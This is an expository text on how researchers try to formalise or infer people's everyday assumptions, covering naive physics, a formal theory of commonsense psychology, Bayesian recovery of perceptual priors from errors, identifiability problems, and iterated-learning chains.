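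Patrick Hayes proposed a more theoretical approach in his 1979 "Naive Physics Manifesto". He thought AI researchers spent too much time on toy problems, and asked them to formalise a large part of everyday physical knowledge before worrying about programs that would use it. His own attempt to formalise knowledge of liquids shows why this is difficult. A cup is the same cup after someone moves it, but coffee can divide between two cups or soak into a cloth, and a river remains while its water flows away. Hayes therefore identified bodies of liquid by the places that contained them. He sorted their possible states by whether the liquid was still or moving, in bulk or finely divided, and resting on something or falling.

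Others formalised further pieces, but nobody assembled them into the large theory that Hayes wanted. Formalising even a single episode took a lot of work. Davis posed the problem of cracking an egg into a bowl, with variations that a good theory should handle, such as an upside-down bowl or a hard-boiled egg. Leora Morgenstern's 2001 treatment of the problem filled 52 pages of a logic journal.

Researchers kept arguing for explicit knowledge after these projects. *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, which Marcus co-wrote in Communications of the ACM when the language model GPT-3 was new, gives a simple example of its appeal. If a program stores the statements that Kennedy visited Berlin and that Berlin is part of Germany, it can infer that he visited Germany, and anyone can inspect the steps. The article recommends starting with time, space, causality, and basic knowledge of objects and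 people. Being able to inspect the steps is still an advantage, although the article's complaints about what neural networks could not do have dated badly.

### A formal theory of everyday psychology

The most thorough attempt to write down what people assume about minds is *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (2017), by Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs at the University of Southern California. Earlier logical theories of the mind had dealt with little besides belief and intention. Gordon and Hobbs thought that researchers should settle what a theory has to cover before starting on the logic.

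Gordon began with plans, because a description of a plan usually mentions what people want, notice, expect and remember. He collected 372 strategies from ten fields, including business, warfare, education and musical performance, by reading, interviewing practitioners and watching them. One came from a concert pianist who learned hard passages by watching his hands instead of relying on the feel of the keys, because he sometimes remembered what he saw better than what he felt. A description of this strategy that leaves out the piano still needs concepts such as paying attention to something one perceives and intending to memorise it.

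Writing out all 372 strategies in this way took 8,844 concepts. Merging the duplicates and synonyms left 988, which fell into 48 areas. Thirty of these areas, with 635 concepts, were about the mind.

The list was uneven, with only three concepts for memory, so the team looked for more in English expressions. They held brainstorming sessions, sometimes with a dozen or more native speakers competing to think of expressions such as "it made him think of the crash". They added more expressions from dictionaries and thesauruses, then wrote search patterns and ran them on novels and other books. In a test, the patterns found about 82% of the relevant expressions, and about 95% of their matches were correct. The researchers then sorted the sentences by hand into groups with the same meaning. The list for memory grew from three concepts to twelve, among them repression, being reminded, and forgetting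 to do something one had planned. Each area typically took a team of graduate students two weeks of full-time work, and the revised list for all thirty areas had 528 concepts.

The finished book has about 1,400 axioms in 29 theories of psychology and 16 background theories. The background theories exist because everyday psychology relies on notions that have nothing to do with minds. According to *Encoding Commonsense Knowledge*, from the university's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), the two men drafted the psychological theories first, then went back to axiomatise the sets, scales, change, causality and time they had been using.

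Their theory of memory illustrates the axioms. It divides the mind into a memory and a focus of attention, which holds what a person is consciously thinking about. Each concept in memory has some degree of accessibility, and a person cannot retrieve a concept whose accessibility is below a threshold. According to one axiom, if a person associates one concept with another, the second becomes more accessible when the first enters the focus. The increase may or may not be enough for the person to remember the second concept.

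People use this assumption whenever they leave a box of dishwasher soap by the front door to remind themselves to start the dishwasher. A related principle is that the more important something is to a person, the more accessible it tends to be. This helps explain why a woman may be angry when her husband forgets their wedding anniversary, since he would have remembered it if it had been important to him. Their whole argument may depend on this principle without either of them stating it.

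Writing definitions also forces choices that ordinary speakers never notice. Hobbs and Gordon (2010), in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, set out to axiomatise trying, success, failure and importance, among other notions. In an earlier sketch, they had defined trying to achieve a goal as doing what one believes tends to bring it about, and intending those actions to bring it about. Without the condition about intention, a man who wants to lose weight and walks to work only because his car has broken down would count as trying to lose weight.

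Their way of deciding what to cover is much better than relying on one researcher's intuition, but it finds only what people have words or plans for. It would miss an assumption too obvious to have a name, as Cyc's developers did. The theory also describes how people think they think, which Nisbett and Wilson found can differ from how they actually think. This difference is not a problem if a machine only has to follow a quarrel about an anniversary, but it matters more if the machine has to predict whether the man will remember the anniversary next year.

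A prior also needs numbers, and the memory axiom gives only the direction of a change in accessibility, not its size. In 2016 Gordon added probabilities to rules of this kind and used them to interpret the behaviour of moving triangles like those in a famous psychology film. The program answered 91 of 100 questions correctly, but it worked in a very small domain, using rules that people had written by hand.

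### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought the whole enterprise was mistaken. From the 1960s on, he argued that background understanding is mostly skill, and that a skill is not a set of statements that someone has yet to write down. One of his examples was how far apart people stand, which varies with the culture, the setting and the relationship. People adjust this distance constantly without having learned any rule.

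He had two main arguments. The first is that rules need interpretation. Someone who applies "stand closer to friends" must recognise who counts as a friend and when a crowded lift makes the rule irrelevant. If further rules govern that recognition, they need interpreting too, so at some point the person must know what to do without a rule. The second, which he and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986), is that people follow rules as beginners but, once they are experts, respond directly to situations that resemble ones they have met. An interviewer who demands rules from an expert therefore gets the ones the expert learned as a beginner. On this view, Feigenbaum's bottleneck was a sign that he was looking for rules that experts don't use.

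The surgeons' results partly support Dreyfus. Experts omitted most of their decisions, as he would have expected, but prompting recovered some of these, so they could put at least that part into words. PUFF's success is also a problem for his view, because its 55 rules worked whether or not the specialist had ever followed them.

A skill can be modelled even if the person who has it cannot state it. Polanyi gives an example in *Personal Knowledge*. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride, but it describes what riders do, and an engineer could build it into a machine. The regress of interpretation does not arise, because the machine's steering can respond to lean and speed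 without consulting a statement about them.

The model doesn't have to be a formula, either. Chehreghani (2022), in *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence*, answers Dreyfus with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program learns for words or objects so that related ones end up close together. He suggests that closeness can carry unconscious knowledge, as when "water" lies nearer to "downward" than to "upward". This is too simple, because distance is the same in both directions and so can't represent another of his examples of common sense, that a knife cuts cheese but cheese doesn't cut a knife. Modern language models do far more with their embeddings than measure distances, and they learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone having written that knowledge as rules.

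Dreyfus was probably right that much of this knowledge does not exist in anyone's head as sentences that an interviewer could collect. But it may still be recoverable, since a modeller can look for it in how people lean, steer, judge and choose.

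## Inferring a prior from the errors people make

The best-developed way to find the priors in people's judgements uses their mistakes. Suppose a schoolteacher and a retirement-home nurse guess the age of a 40-year-old stranger from a photograph. If the photograph is sharp, both will probably say about 40. If it is badly blurred, the teacher will tend to guess lower and the nurse higher, because both rely more on the ages they usually see. Researchers can infer these priors from the errors without asking about them, even if neither person knows they are relying on them.

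Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. When evidence is weak, many hypotheses fit it about equally well, so the prior has more influence on the posterior. A researcher can therefore weaken the evidence, measure how far and in which direction judgements shift, and infer the prior that would explain the shift. Vision scientists have done much of this work, since they can control what reaches the eye and collect thousands of judgements from one person.

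### Light from above

A flat disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump. It looks like a dent when the picture is turned upside down. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below produce the same shading, so viewers can't tell from the shading alone which one the picture shows. Viewers who see a bump must be assuming that the light comes from above.

Scientists have described illusions of this kind since the eighteenth century, but as *Where is the light?* points out, a demonstration gives only a qualitative impression of the assumption. To measure it, researchers rotate the disc and ask at each angle whether it looks like a bump or a dent. The angle that gets the most "bump" answers shows where the person expects the light to be. *Where is the light?* estimated this prior for each observer without assuming its mathematical shape. The prior typically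 peaked above and somewhat to the left, though people differed.

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, tested whether experience could change where people assume light comes from. People first judged by sight, using one eye, whether discs were bumps or dents. They then trained with discs they could also touch, which felt like bumps or dents consistent with a light 30° to one side of where each person had assumed it was. When they judged by sight alone again, their assumed light direction had shifted toward the trained one. The training also changed their answers in a different task, judging how light or dark the surfaces of a folded card were.

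Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, repeated the training to study the learning in more detail. Each person first made 192 judgements, eight at each of 24 angles. They wore a device that pushed back against a finger wherever the virtual surface was. In each training trial they felt four objects, saw one of them again, said whether it was a bump or a dent, and then touched it to check. Eleven people trained this way, and their assumed light direction shifted within the first three-hour session. It was still different several days later, although they had spent those days in ordinary light, mostly from overhead.

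Another eleven people had the same training but also saw the objects in three dimensions through special glasses. They learned much less, despite the extra information. The glasses showed them the true shape at once, so they never made a mistake that touch could correct. A third group of ten people, who did not touch the objects, saw the three-dimensional view only intermittently, after the flat version. They learned as much as the people who had trained by touch alone. Adams and colleagues concluded that the visual system revises an assumption fastest when the assumption has just produced an error, which they call the "oops" factor.

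A few hours of training can shift people's assumption that light comes from above, but this doesn't show that they learn the assumption from scratch. In 1970 Wayne Hershberger reported that chickens raised in cages lit from below still treated shading as if the light came from above.

The light experiments measure the direction people expect light to come from better than they measure how certain people are of it. In 2010, Adams and colleagues estimated each person's prior by ignoring noise in how people saw the shading and assuming that people answer "bump" in proportion to its posterior probability, instead of always choosing the likelier shape. These choices should hardly affect the direction of the prior's peak, because symmetrical noise blurs the answers equally on both sides of it, but they do affect the prior's width. Someone who is certain where the light is but sees the shading poorly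 can give the same mixture of answers as someone who sees the shading perfectly but is unsure about the light.

### Things move slowly

Faint moving patterns usually look slower than clear ones moving at the same speed. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this and many other motion illusions in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (2002) by assuming that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast. A faint pattern gives a noisier measurement, so the expectation of slow motion lowers the estimated speed more.

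The same two assumptions explain why people tend to see a narrow, faint rhombus move diagonally when it is moving straight across a screen. Each edge alone is compatible with many motions, and when the edges are hard to see, a slow diagonal motion fits them almost as well as the true one. When the rhombus is easy to see, people see its true motion.

Weiss and colleagues chose the shape of the slow-speed prior partly because it made the mathematics convenient. Stocker and Simoncelli, in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception* (2006), tried to recover the shape from people's answers. Their method depends on a short calculation. Suppose the measured speed is *m*, the noise has variance σ², and the logarithm of the prior is close to a straight line with slope *a* over the range of speeds the person is considering. The speed with the highest posterior probability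 is then

$$\hat{v} = m + a\sigma^2$$

If slow speeds are more probable, the slope *a* is negative and the estimate falls below the measurement. The error is the slope times the noise variance, so an error of −1 could come from a slope of −1 and a noise variance of 1, or from a slope of −0.25 and a noise variance of 4. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the errors alone whether someone has a strong expectation and good eyesight or a weak expectation and poor eyesight.

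Stocker and Simoncelli got around this by also measuring how much people's answers varied. In this model, a person's answers to the same pattern differ only because the measurement varies, so the spread of the answers gives σ². Dividing the error by σ² gives the slope of the prior at that speed, and adding up the slopes across many speeds gives the whole prior.

Five observers took part, three of whom knew the purpose of the experiment. The observers looked at a central cross while two patches of drifting stripes appeared for a second, one on each side, and pressed a button to say which was moving faster. The patches varied in speed and contrast, and each observer judged each of 72 combinations 80 times.

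All five priors were highest at the slowest speed tested and fell steadily as speed increased. They fell much less sharply than the bell curve in earlier models, so the observers seemed to treat fast motion as unusual, but far less so than those models had assumed. The fitted model, with 18 adjustable numbers, predicted the answers almost as well as drawing a separate curve for each of the 72 combinations, which takes 144 adjustable numbers.

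The fit is impressive, but it can't show that the slow-speed prior is the right explanation. Some researchers have found that fast patterns look faster when they are faint, the opposite of what the prior predicts. None of the five observers showed this effect, but Stocker and Simoncelli admitted that the model could have fitted it with a prior that rose again at high speeds. They thought a better test would be to use the prior and noise recovered from one task to predict the same person's answers in another.

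Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026), in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, question whether contrast changes the noise at all. They had people compare the speeds of two sets of stripes, one faint and one clear, and adjusted the speed of one set. People needed a larger difference in speed to tell the sets apart when the experimenters adjusted the faint one. If low contrast only added noise, it should not have mattered which set the experimenters adjusted. Yu and colleagues suggest that low contrast makes perceived speed rise less steeply with real speed, without necessarily making it noisier.

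This has so far appeared only in a conference abstract, and a slow-speed prior could cause some of the same asymmetry. If the prior makes a faint pattern seem to move at 80% of its real speed, an experimenter must speed the pattern up by more to make it look a given amount faster. Another proposal is that people have learned how speed and contrast are related in natural scenes. The illusion would then reveal an assumption about that relationship rather than an assumption that things usually move slowly.

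### Different priors behind the same behaviour

A modeller trying to recover a prior has to deal with three unknowns. Besides the prior and the likelihood, there is the *loss function*, which is how costly each kind of error is to the person making the judgement. A Bayesian observer with measurement *x* gives the answer that minimises the expected loss:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \arg\min_{s'} \int L(s', s)\,P(x \mid s)\,P(s)\,ds$$

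Here *s* is the true state of the world, such as the speed of a pattern, *s′* is a possible answer, and *L(s′, s)* is the loss from giving that answer when the truth is *s*. The loss, likelihood and prior appear only as a product, so multiplying each by a different function of *s* leaves the best answer for every measurement unchanged, as long as the product of the three functions is constant.

A driver who brakes at the slightest movement between parked cars might think a child will run out one time in ten, and consider hitting a child 90 times as bad as braking for nothing. Or she might think it will happen one time in a hundred, and consider hitting a child 990 times as bad. With these invented numbers, multiplying the odds of a child running out by how many times worse it is to hit one gives 10 in both cases (1/9 × 90 = 1/99 × 990 = 10). She therefore brakes on the same evidence, and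 nobody can tell from her driving whether she is pessimistic or merely careful. Anyone inferring people's values from their behaviour has the same difficulty.

This is a problem of *identifiability*, or whether the data could in principle single out one set of hidden causes. *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, 2014) pointed out that researchers were trusting these models to recover what was in people's minds, even though several combinations of prior, likelihood and loss could produce indistinguishable behaviour.

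The prior and the noise can trade off even when everyone agrees on the loss. Suppose a spot flashes on a screen and two people, Anna and Ben, mark where they saw it. Both expect spots near the centre, and both their priors and their noise follow bell curves. The best estimate of the spot's distance from the centre is then the measured distance multiplied by

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{prior}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

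Anna has a strong expectation and good eyesight. Ben's expectation is weaker, but so is his eyesight.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prior | 4 | 16 |
| Variance of the noise | 1 | 4 |
| Fraction of the distance kept | 4/5 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Fraction kept after adding noise of variance 3 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 16/23 ≈ 0.70 |

If the spot is 5 cm from the centre, both place it at 4 cm on average. An experimenter who looked only at their average errors would think they had the same prior. But if the experimenter blurs the spot enough to add noise of variance 3, Anna's average drops to 2.5 cm and Ben's only to about 3.5 cm. The extra blur shifts Anna's average more because she started with less noise and a stronger expectation.

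Even before the blurring, Ben's marks would be more scattered than Anna's, and Stocker and Simoncelli used this kind of difference as their clue. However, marks can also scatter because a hand is unsteady or attention wanders. Adding a known amount of noise partly avoids this problem, but only if Anna and Ben correctly allow for how much less they can now see.

Acerbi and colleagues tested how closely the data from two kinds of experiment constrained the inferred prior. When people estimated lengths of time, some experimental designs removed the ambiguity much better than others. When people judged speed, the inferred priors, which favored slow speeds, were fairly robust.

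Later results are more encouraging. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, showed mathematically that, under broadly applicable conditions, behaviour can in principle identify both the prior and the way the senses encode the world if the loss function is known. When the loss function is unknown, the prior and the loss can be confounded, but data from several levels of noise, either in the stimulus or inside the observer, resolve this. A 2025 preprint, *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, supports these conclusions with simulations and existing behavioural data. According to the preprint, reliable recovery often requires several noise levels, even where the theory guarantees that an answer exists.

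Many experiments could meet that requirement, but meeting it wouldn't help with the driver. Her estimate of the danger and her fear of it enter every decision as a single product, and fog would change neither. To separate them, a researcher has to restrict the loss function, for instance by assuming that the loss depends only on the size of the error. That is reasonable for someone marking a spot on a screen, where being 1 cm too far left is presumably no worse than being 1 cm too far right, but not for a driver, for whom failing to see a child is much worse than braking for a shadow. An experimenter can try to impose a loss function by paying people for accuracy, though people may still care about things that don't affect the payment. Sampling methods, in which each answer helps to generate the next question, are meant to recover the prior without fitting a full model of this kind.

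Researchers have begun to use the same approach beyond the senses, to study decisions. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, and Kahneman and Tversky built this pattern into prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) proposes that this happens because people represent probabilities noisily and correct the noisy values with a prior. If so, these errors reveal what people expect probabilities to be, but a modeller still has to separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the noise, as with the speed of the stripes.

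### The just-so objection

Some psychologists think Bayesian modelling has more fundamental problems than unidentified parameters. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised Bayesian modellers for showing that behaviour was rational under assumptions chosen for the purpose, while paying too little attention to mental processes and to the environment people live in. The next year Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many of the results "just-so stories", because modellers could choose the prior, the likelihood and the loss after seeing the data. They also complained that modellers seldom checked whether a simpler, non-Bayesian model would do as well.

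People expect a large box to be heavier than a small one, but when they lift two boxes of equal weight, the small one feels heavier. A researcher who assumed that errors lean towards expectations, when this one leans away, would wrongly conclude that people expect small boxes to be heavier. In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams showed that a Bayesian model could explain the illusion if it included assumptions about the density of objects. Their explanation may be correct, but a framework that can explain errors in either direction gets little support from explaining one of them.

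Parpart, Jones and Love found that shortcuts like choosing a flat by its rent alone are equivalent to Bayesian inference with extreme priors, even though they look nothing like it. One could take this as an insight into why the shortcuts work, or as a sign that calling something Bayesian rules out very little.

Griffiths and three colleagues replied to the critics in 2012 that the Bayesian framework is a way of stating theories, and that only particular models can be right or wrong. They added that describing the problem a mind has to solve doesn't imply that the mind solves it perfectly. These are fair defences of the framework, but they don't make any particular fitted prior more believable.

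A stronger reply is to compare the inferred prior with a separate measurement. In 2011 Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli inferred what people expected about the orientation of edges from their errors in judging noisy patterns. They also measured the orientation of edges in a large set of photographs. Both the inferred priors and the distribution of edges in the photographs peaked at vertical and horizontal. The photograph measurements did not depend on anyone's answers, so the researchers couldn't have adjusted them to match.

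The slow-speed prior lacks such a check. Stocker and Simoncelli explain that the speeds reaching the eye are hard to measure because the eyes, head and body also move. People's expectations may also change with the setting, or the brain may be unable to represent the true distribution. A mismatch with the environment would therefore not prove the recovered prior wrong, though a match would make it much more credible.

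### Whether the prior is in the head

A prior that passes these tests might still be only a compact description of behaviour. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), the philosopher Rescorla defends the realist position that if a Bayesian model explains people's judgements well, we have good reason to think it at least approximately describes their actual mental states and processes. On this view, Anna's expectation that spots appear near the centre is a real mental state that helps cause her errors.

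Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026), think the debate has stalled because people confuse the problem a mind solves with the steps it takes to solve it. They propose testing a narrower claim, that the mind explicitly applies Bayes' rule. Suppose someone has to say whether a briefly flashed figure belongs to category A or B. A mind that used Bayes' rule would work out how likely its evidence was under each category, combine this with each category's prior probability, and compare the results. Another mind might answer "A" whenever the evidence for A was strong enough.

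The two models can make the same predictions in a simple experiment, so Xue and Rahnev recommend varying several things at once. For instance, people could judge the tilt of striped patches under four priors, four reward systems and four contrast levels. The two models would be much less likely to make the same predictions across all 64 combinations.

Experiments on confidence provide the best evidence so far. Participants make a judgement and then say how sure they are, so the experiments come close to asking for the probability that Bayes' rule would compute. According to Xue and Rahnev, recent comparisons favour models in which people base their confidence on the strength of the evidence without applying Bayes' rule. They call these findings preliminary and limited to confidence in perceptual decisions. Repeated failures in such comparisons would not refute Bayesian models as accounts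 of the problem people are solving, but would make it harder to believe that the models describe how people solve it.

If people have a single stored assumption about where light comes from, changing it in one task should change it in every task that depends on it. The light experiments give mixed evidence for this. In a 2004 experiment, training by touch carried over to judgements of lightness. But *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* found that training which changed people's assumed light direction when they judged shapes did not change it when they searched for an odd disc among others. The same training weakened a second assumption, that objects bulge outwards, even in the search task.

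*Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa, 2021) argues that people use separate lighting assumptions for judging shape and judging lightness. People can also hold different assumptions for different surroundings. In *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* (Kerrigan and Adams, 2013), participants learned to expect a light source 10° away from its usual place when the light was green, but not when it was red.

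A mind could contain several lighting priors, so these results don't refute realism. But they make it risky to assume that one measurement has captured a single light-from-above prior. If people's assumptions change with the task or the colour of the light, a machine with only one of those assumptions will make mistakes when the conditions change.

### Whether illusions vary across cultures

The inferred prior also depends on whose errors researchers measure. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with fins that open outwards at its ends looks longer than an equal line with arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits organised tests of the illusion in more than a dozen societies. American students judged the lines equal only when the one with arrowheads was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled.

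Segall and his colleagues thought that the difference came from buildings. The line with outward fins resembles the far corner of a room, and the line with arrowheads resembles the near corner of a box. If two lines are the same length in the image, the one farther away must be longer. People who grow up among rectangular rooms, unlike those who grow up among round huts, would learn to see such lines as corners. The illusion would then reveal a prior that only some cultures have.

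Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued against this explanation in 2025. They pointed out that several animal species see the illusion, that it works with curves or dots instead of straight fins, and that people can experience it by touch. They also cited a 2015 study in which Pawan Sinha's group tested nine children, blind since birth, within two days of surgery that gave them sight. The children saw the illusion immediately, before they could have learned what the corners of rooms look like. Amir and Firestone also found the old cross-cultural data inconsistent and some of the methods poor.

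That is a strong case against the explanation based on buildings, but it doesn't show that perception is the same everywhere. Also in 2025, Ivan Kroupin and colleagues reported in a preprint that people in Britain and the United States nearly always saw rectangles first in a pattern called the Coffer illusion. Most Himba people from villages in rural Namibia saw circles first, and many of them had trouble finding the rectangles. Both shapes are in the picture, so the result shows a large difference in which pattern people notice, not that one group misjudges a length the other judges correctly.

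The Müller-Lyer dispute also shows the risk of inferring priors from errors. For decades, psychologists could explain the illusion by an assumption about corners, which even seemed to vary with the local architecture. But if newly sighted children and fish make the same error, its main cause is probably something else, perhaps the way the visual system locates the end of a line when other lines are close to it. Fitting a prior for corners to the American students' answers would then have given a precise number for an assumption the students might not have been making.

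## Drawing samples of a prior from chains of human judgements

Priors about everyday quantities are easier to check than an assumption about corners, because public records show how long people live and how much films earn. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) compared such records with the guesses of 350 undergraduates.

Each question gave the students one number, from which they guessed a total. For example, they guessed to what age a 39-year-old man would live, how much a film would take in total if it had taken $40 million so far, and how long a pharaoh would reign in total if he had already ruled for 11 years. Each student made one guess on each of five topics, and the number in the question varied from student to student.

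Bayes' rule gives a best guess for any prior. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that we are equally likely to come across a man at any point in his life. If he lives to age *T*, the likelihood of meeting him at any age up to then is 1/*T*. They took the best guess to be the median of the posterior, so his true life span is as likely to be above it as below it. Life spans roughly follow a bell curve centred on 75, so the best guess for a man of 18, 39 or 51 is about 75. For a man of 96, it is only slightly more than 96.

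Film takings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn a fortune. The prior probability of a total *T* is proportional to *T* raised to the power −γ, and the best guess is then a fixed multiple of the amount *t* that the film has taken so far:

$$P(T \mid t) \propto \frac{1}{T}\,T^{-\gamma} \quad (T \ge t), \qquad T_{\text{guess}} = 2^{1/\gamma}\,t$$

For real films the multiple is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million so far should end up with about $60 million. Applied to human lifespans, the same rule would absurdly predict that a ten-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather will live to 112. Reigns of pharaohs have a third kind of distribution, for which the best guess of the total adds a fixed number of years to the time already reigned.

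The students' median guesses followed the right rule for each topic. For life spans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and terms in the US House of Representatives, they were indistinguishable from the best guesses. For pharaohs' reigns, they had the right pattern but were somewhat too high. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, which is too long. When they gave the model a prior based on that answer, its predictions closely matched the original guesses.

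Griffiths and Tenenbaum also used students' guesses to infer a prior for how long callers spend on hold, which they couldn't look up because researchers disagree about how waiting times are distributed. A power law with γ = 2.43 fitted the guesses best. Under that prior, someone who has been on hold for three minutes expects to wait about four in total. But Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared only three families of distributions, and they had to assume that people were making the best guess their prior allowed.

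People's priors don't always match the world, even on familiar subjects. The Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus* describes later work in which people who knew a public transport system underestimated quantities related to it, while people who didn't, such as Australians guessing about buses in Beijing, overestimated them. The researchers suggested that people can work out the length of a pharaoh's reign from facts they can recall, such as how long people live and how long modern monarchs have reigned, but have no similar facts to use for buses.

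### The crowd and the individual

In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei pointed out that each student had made only one guess per topic. The group's medians matched the Bayesian model, but perhaps no single student knew the distribution.

They proposed a much simpler model called MinK, in which each person remembers only a few cases, typically two. Suppose a student knows that one grandfather died at 70 and the other at 89. Asked to what age a man of 50 will live, she answers 70, the lower of the two ages. For a man of 80, she answers 89, because 70 is no longer possible. For a man of 95, neither case helps, so she adds a bit to his age. Her guesses are crude, but other students have different grandfathers, and the median of all their guesses comes close to the Bayesian answer. MinK fitted the 2006 data even better than the Bayesian model did. If MinK is right, the recovered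 prior describes the group, and a machine given that prior would have knowledge that no one person in the group had.

Asking each person many questions would not easily settle the matter, because MinK's predictions depend heavily on which cases the person remembers, and the experimenter doesn't know which those are. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, got around this by using each answer to generate the next question, a procedure called *iterated learning*. It relies on a mathematical result about the distribution that such chains converge to.

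### Why the chain settles on the prior

Linguists first used iterated learning as a model of how languages change. Each learner hears some sentences, infers the language from them, and produces new sentences, which are all that the next learner hears. In *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain conditions, the chain eventually produces each language with a probability equal to its probability under the learners' prior.

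A chain of gossip about a dog shows how this works (the numbers are invented). The dog is either friendly or unfriendly. A friendly dog wags its tail at 80% of meetings and an unfriendly one at 40%. Everyone in the chain starts with a 90% belief that a dog is friendly. Each person then does three things:

1. She hears one report, which is either "it wagged" or "it didn't wag".
2. She combines the report with her prior and decides whether the dog is friendly.
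3. She makes up a new report to fit her decision, saying "it wagged" 80% of the time if she decided the dog was friendly and 40% of the time if not. The next person hears only this report.

If people decide by *sampling* from their posterior, someone who is 75% sure the dog is friendly says so 75% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching. The table compares this with always choosing the more probable hypothesis.

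| Report heard | Posterior for "friendly" | Chance of deciding "friendly" if people sample | Chance if people pick the best hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wagged | 0.72 / 0.76 = 0.947 | 0.947 | 1 |
| It didn't wag | 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.750 | 0.750 | 1 |

If the previous person decided the dog was friendly, the next person decides the same with probability 0.8 × 0.947 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.908. If the previous person decided it was unfriendly, the next person decides it is friendly with probability 0.4 × 0.947 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.829. A chain that starts with an unfriendly dog has an 82.9% chance of "friendly" at the first listener, 89.4% at the second, and 90.0% at the third, where it stays.

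It stays there because the changes cancel out. Imagine a thousand such chains, with 900 people currently saying "friendly" and 100 saying "unfriendly". At the next step, about 83 of the 900 chains switch to "unfriendly" and about 83 of the 100 switch to "friendly", leaving 900 and 100 again. The same argument works for any number of hypotheses. If the last person's hypothesis *h′* has probability *P(h′)*, then the probability that the next person chooses *h* is

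$$\sum_{d} P(h \mid d) \sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = \sum_{d} P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

The last step holds because averaging the posterior over the data expected under the prior gives back the prior. Informally, the prior affects every decision in the chain, while the first report is evidence that enters only once.

In this example, people who always pick the most probable hypothesis decide that the dog is friendly whatever they hear, because even after "it didn't wag" the probability is 75%. The chain is at 100% from the first listener onwards, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that people are certain every dog is friendly. With any prior between one third and three quarters, these people believe the latest report, and the chain settles at two thirds. A researcher then couldn't tell whether people had started at 40% or at 70%. Griffiths and Kalish found the same thing in an example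 with two languages. Over a wide range of priors, the outcome depended only on how much the languages overlapped and how noisy the speech was.

The proof also requires that everyone in the chain has the same prior and that the chain can move between hypotheses. If friendly dogs always wagged their tails and unfriendly ones never did, everyone would repeat the first report forever. People must also be right about how probable each report is under each hypothesis, and they may be wrong in experiments where a computer produces the reports.

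### Chains of real people

In 2007 the same three researchers tried this with 288 students. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and adjusted a vertical bar to predict the height that went with it. For the first 50 trials the computer showed the correct height afterwards. In another 50 it gave no feedback, and the student's answers became the "correct" heights for the next student. There were 32 chains of nine students. Depending on the chain, the first student was taught heights that rose with the horizontal bar's length, fell with it, followed a U-shape, or were paired with it at random.

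By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising straight line, including most of those that began with random pairs. Three had settled on a falling line, and one had not settled. Earlier experiments had shown that people find rising lines easiest to learn, so the researchers knew roughly what the prior should look like, and the results matched it. The three falling lines would be expected if people also gave such lines a small prior probability. However, 32 chains are too few to measure that probability, and in all eight chains that began with a falling line, the line lasted at least one generation.

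In the 2009 experiment, 35 people in Australia and the United States each formed their own chains by answering 20 questions on each of eight topics, in shuffled order. If someone said that a 39-year-old man would live to 76, the next question about life spans gave an age chosen at random between 0 and 76. This random choice served the same purpose as the made-up report about the dog.

MinK predicts that a chain will eventually get stuck on one answer. Sooner or later the random age falls below the lowest age the person remembers, and she answers with that lowest remembered age. The age in the next question can't be higher than her answer, so she gives the same answer from then on. In simulations with two remembered cases, at least 94% of chains had stuck on a single answer after ten questions for five of the six topics that Lewandowsky and colleagues analysed, and 77% had for the sixth, film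 takings.

Real people did not get stuck. In the last ten questions on each topic, their answers tended to rise with the number in the question. This was true of all but one person for film takings, but only 19 of the 35 for film running times, where a Bayesian with the right prior would also give almost the same answer every time. The starting numbers stopped having a detectable effect within four questions.

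Lewandowsky and colleagues also compared the distribution of final answers with each model's predictions. The average discrepancy was 11.1 for the Bayesian model and 30.1 for MinK with two remembered cases. These averages overstate the difference because they combine quantities measured in millions of dollars, years and minutes, and film takings alone account for about four fifths of the gap. MinK did slightly better on poems and life spans. The continued changes in individual answers are stronger evidence against MinK.

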